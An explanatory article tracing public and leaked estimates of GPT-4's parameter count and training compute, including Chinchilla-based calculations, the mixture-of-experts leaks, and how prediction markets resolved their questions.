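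Altman contradicted the 100 trillion figure at the online meetup in September 2021. According to people who attended, he said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more computation. He also expected people to stop comparing models by parameter count, just as they had stopped comparing processors by gigahertz. Accounts differ on what would improve the model instead. One person described a version of GPT-3 trained for much longer, while another remembered Altman stressing changes to the model's structure. Metaculus's parameter question had closed two months earlier, so its forecasters made their predictions without this information.

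### Chinchilla and McAleese's calculation

In 2022, research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a theoretical reason to expect a smaller GPT-4. Earlier OpenAI research had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, it trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its older 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but on four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better. DeepMind's finding implied that GPT-3 was far too large for the 300 billion tokens it had been trained on.

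In February 2023, McAleese used DeepMind's result to estimate GPT-4's size. He first estimated the training compute, assuming that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip doing 160 trillion operations a second. His median estimate was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute, with an interquartile range of 3.2 to 9.7 × 10²⁴.

He then looked up the best model size for that much compute. DeepMind had calculated it by three methods, and McAleese averaged them:

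| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.22 × 10²⁴ | 6.67 trillion |
| 280 billion | 1.90 × 10²⁵ | 11.03 trillion |
| 520 billion | 7.07 × 10²⁵ | 22.63 trillion |

His compute estimate falls between the first two rows, which gives a model of 175 to 280 billion parameters. His best guess was 200 billion, but he then used 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, to predict GPT-4's performance.

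The number of chips was the weakest input. One commenter pointed out that Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips by May 2020. Another pointed out that OpenAI had expanded it heavily since, so the true number could be above 15,000. The calculation also assumed a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, as GPT-3 does.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not give GPT-4's size at the launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also leaves out the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report's charts of performance against compute use GPT-4's own training run as the unit, so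 readers can see that OpenAI predicted some results from models with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but cannot work out how much compute that was.

OpenAI staff confirmed that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor. Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki thought the model's larger size partly explained its better accuracy. A month later, according to Futurism's *Bigger, Not Always Better*, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, but he, like Pachocki, gave no parameter count.

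Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that OpenAI had written 98 pages and disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Critics quoted by The Verge in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* said that the secrecy went against OpenAI's founding principles and made the work harder to replicate. Some added that it made safeguards harder for outsiders to develop. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of how much AI companies disclose, gave GPT-4 zero for disclosure of the amount of training data.

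Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision. He told Kahn that the main reason was to keep rivals from copying OpenAI's work quickly, and that safety would become an important reason later, when models could do serious harm. In the interview with The Verge that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly.

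By Sutskever's account, safety was the lesser reason for withholding details in March 2023. Safety is also a stronger reason to withhold a training method than a parameter count, because nobody could build the model from the count alone. The count could still have helped competitors, since a very high one would have suggested that GPT-4 was not a dense model.

Without official figures, outsiders' estimates varied widely. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined OpenAI's chart with the company's older scaling research and estimated about 17 trillion parameters. In the forum thread *GPT-4 Specs*, one user calculated an upper limit of 343 billion, about a fiftieth of that. The user assumed that each copy of GPT-4 ran on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips and that each parameter took up two bytes. McAleese, by then using Epoch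 AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, guessed 400 billion in the same thread, with a range of 100 billion to 1 trillion.

### The leaks

The first specific claim from the press came ten days after the release, when Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters. The article drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's history but did not attribute the number to any of them.

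In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.76 trillion. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people were sharing such information privately. His reply made the claim more credible, but he and Hotz may have heard the same rumour.

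On 10 July 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). In the free part, the firm said GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters and argued that OpenAI was hiding the design because competitors could replicate it. The paid part soon leaked online. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists the main figures as about 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of around $63 million.

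Both leaks describe a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the network come in several versions, called experts. A small additional network selects only some of the experts to process each token. According to the SemiAnalysis figures, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two of them for each token. Another 55 billion parameters were used for every token.

Patel and Wong also gave an argument for this design that does not depend on their sources. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each token. With a trillion parameters of two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes per token. Keeping up with a fast reader takes about 33 tokens a second, or 67 terabytes a second, which they calculated was too much even for a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips and at a low price.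 GPT-4 was therefore probably not a dense model of a trillion parameters, though the argument does not rule out a much smaller dense model.

### Three ways to count the parameters

If the leaked design is right, "how many parameters does GPT-4 have?" has more than one reasonable answer.

| Count | Calculation (billions) | Parameters | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 16 × 111 + 55 | 1,831 billion | 10.5 times |
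| Active for each token | 2 × 111 + 55 | 277 billion | 1.6 times |
| A single expert | 111 | 111 billion | 0.6 times |

The part of GPT-4 that handles images adds more parameters on top.

Altman's statement that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 was wrong by the first count but right by the second. OpenAI may not yet have chosen this design in September 2021, so he may have changed his plans.

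McAleese's estimate of 200 billion parameters was one-ninth of the whole model's size, but much closer to the number of active parameters. Most of the remaining error came from his compute estimate. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, his table gives about 290 billion parameters, very near the leaked number of active parameters.

Traders on Manifold noticed the same difficulty. On *Will GPT-4 be trained (roughly) compute-optimally using the best-known scaling laws*, one asked whether the market would count each expert separately if GPT-4 turned out to be a mixture of experts. Chinchilla trained on about 21 tokens per parameter. With 13 trillion tokens, GPT-4 would have had about 46 per active parameter but only 7 per parameter overall, so whether it trained on too much text or too little by Chinchilla's ratio depends on which parameters are counted. Another trader suggested using scaling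 laws made for mixtures of experts, which avoids the problem.

The leaked numbers can also be checked against each other. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, the total compute is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

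This is within about 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is based on the hardware and training time. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, nearly seven times Epoch's estimate.

The match is good evidence that the leaked figures are at least consistent, but weaker evidence that they are true, because someone inventing a design could have made it fit the 2.1 × 10²⁵ figure, which was public before the SemiAnalysis report. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), which opened on 30 May, already described 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP as about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The leaked text also contains at least one slip, giving 560 trillion operations for producing a token when 280 billion active parameters imply 560 billion.

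### Metaculus's second parameter question

Metaculus users also forecast GPT-4's size on the question that covered an announcement before 2025. The 70 forecasters' last median was 1,765 billion parameters, with an interquartile range of 1,678 to 1,849 billion, according to Metaculus. The upper quartile was only 10% above the lower one, whereas in 2021 it had been six times the lower one.

The range is so narrow that it almost certainly reflects the leaks. Forecasters would have needed to know OpenAI's budget, data and design to within a few percent to reach it independently. Hotz's figure was only 5 billion parameters below the median, and the 1.8 trillion from SemiAnalysis was also inside the range.

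Metaculus resolved this question as "Ambiguous" too, so it never scored the forecasts. OpenAI had not confirmed any number, but Metaculus could have resolved the question from other sources. Its general definition of a credible source allows journalism, and by December 2024 Epoch AI was using 1.8 trillion parameters as GPT-4's size without qualification. The question may have required confirmation from OpenAI, or administrators may have judged the leaks too uncertain. If they had accepted the leaks, forecasters could have earned good scores by copying Hotz's number.

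The 2021 forecast is a better test of foresight. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the median forecast of 3.6 trillion was twice the true value, but the true value was within the interquartile range. That is a respectable result for a forecast made before Chinchilla and almost two years before the release. The forecast did badly if only active parameters are counted, since 280 billion is far below its lower quartile.

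OpenAI had still not disclosed GPT-4's parameter count by April 2026, when *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) listed it among the details missing from the technical report. No later disclosure is known.

### The two questions about training compute

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute either, yet Metaculus settled one of its two questions about it. Tamay's question resolved as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023, when the last median forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵. Barnett's resolved as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2025, and its last median forecast was 3.89 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

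Tamay's question resolved to the same figure as Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch labels "low-precision". Metaculus must therefore have accepted an outside estimate, very probably that one. Barnett's question may have required a figure from OpenAI. Since neither set of resolution criteria survives, it is also possible that the two questions had similar rules and administrators applied them differently.

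A later Manifold market, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, avoids this uncertainty by using OpenAI's number if there is one and otherwise the first credible estimate in a specified database.

The two medians differ by a factor of more than three, although both questions are about the same quantity. The most likely explanation is that many of Barnett's forecasters predicted early and did not return. An older copy of Barnett's page, from when 21 people had forecast, has a median of 3.95 billion petaFLOP and an interquartile range of 2.0 to 9.1 billion. The median barely changed after three more people forecast. These numbers are also close to McAleese's pre-release estimate. Epoch AI's figure, 21 billion petaFLOP, is more than twice the upper quartile, so the crowd would have done poorly if Metaculus had used that figure to settle the question.

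Tamay's forecasters seem to have kept up with the news. A 2023 forum post gives Metaculus's estimate as roughly 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the final median was slightly higher. But the estimate that settled the question had been public since at least May, almost five months before the resolution, and the final median was still 38% below it. Forecasters may have doubted that estimate, or doubted that Metaculus would use it.

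### Polymarket's market

People could also bet real money on GPT-4's size on Polymarket, a prediction platform, which opened a market on the question about a month before the release. In April 2023, Astral Codex Ten noted that this market was having trouble early on because OpenAI had not disclosed the parameter count.

The question was probably the one on Orrery's page *Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?*, which displays Polymarket data. According to the page, the answer was to be based on a consensus of credible reporting. The page shows a price of 50 cents but no trading volume, so the price is not evidence of what traders believed. The market's outcome is not documented.

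Credible reporting might not have settled the question, because the threshold of 500 billion parameters lies between the two leaked counts. The answer would be yes counting the whole model and no counting only the parameters active on each token.
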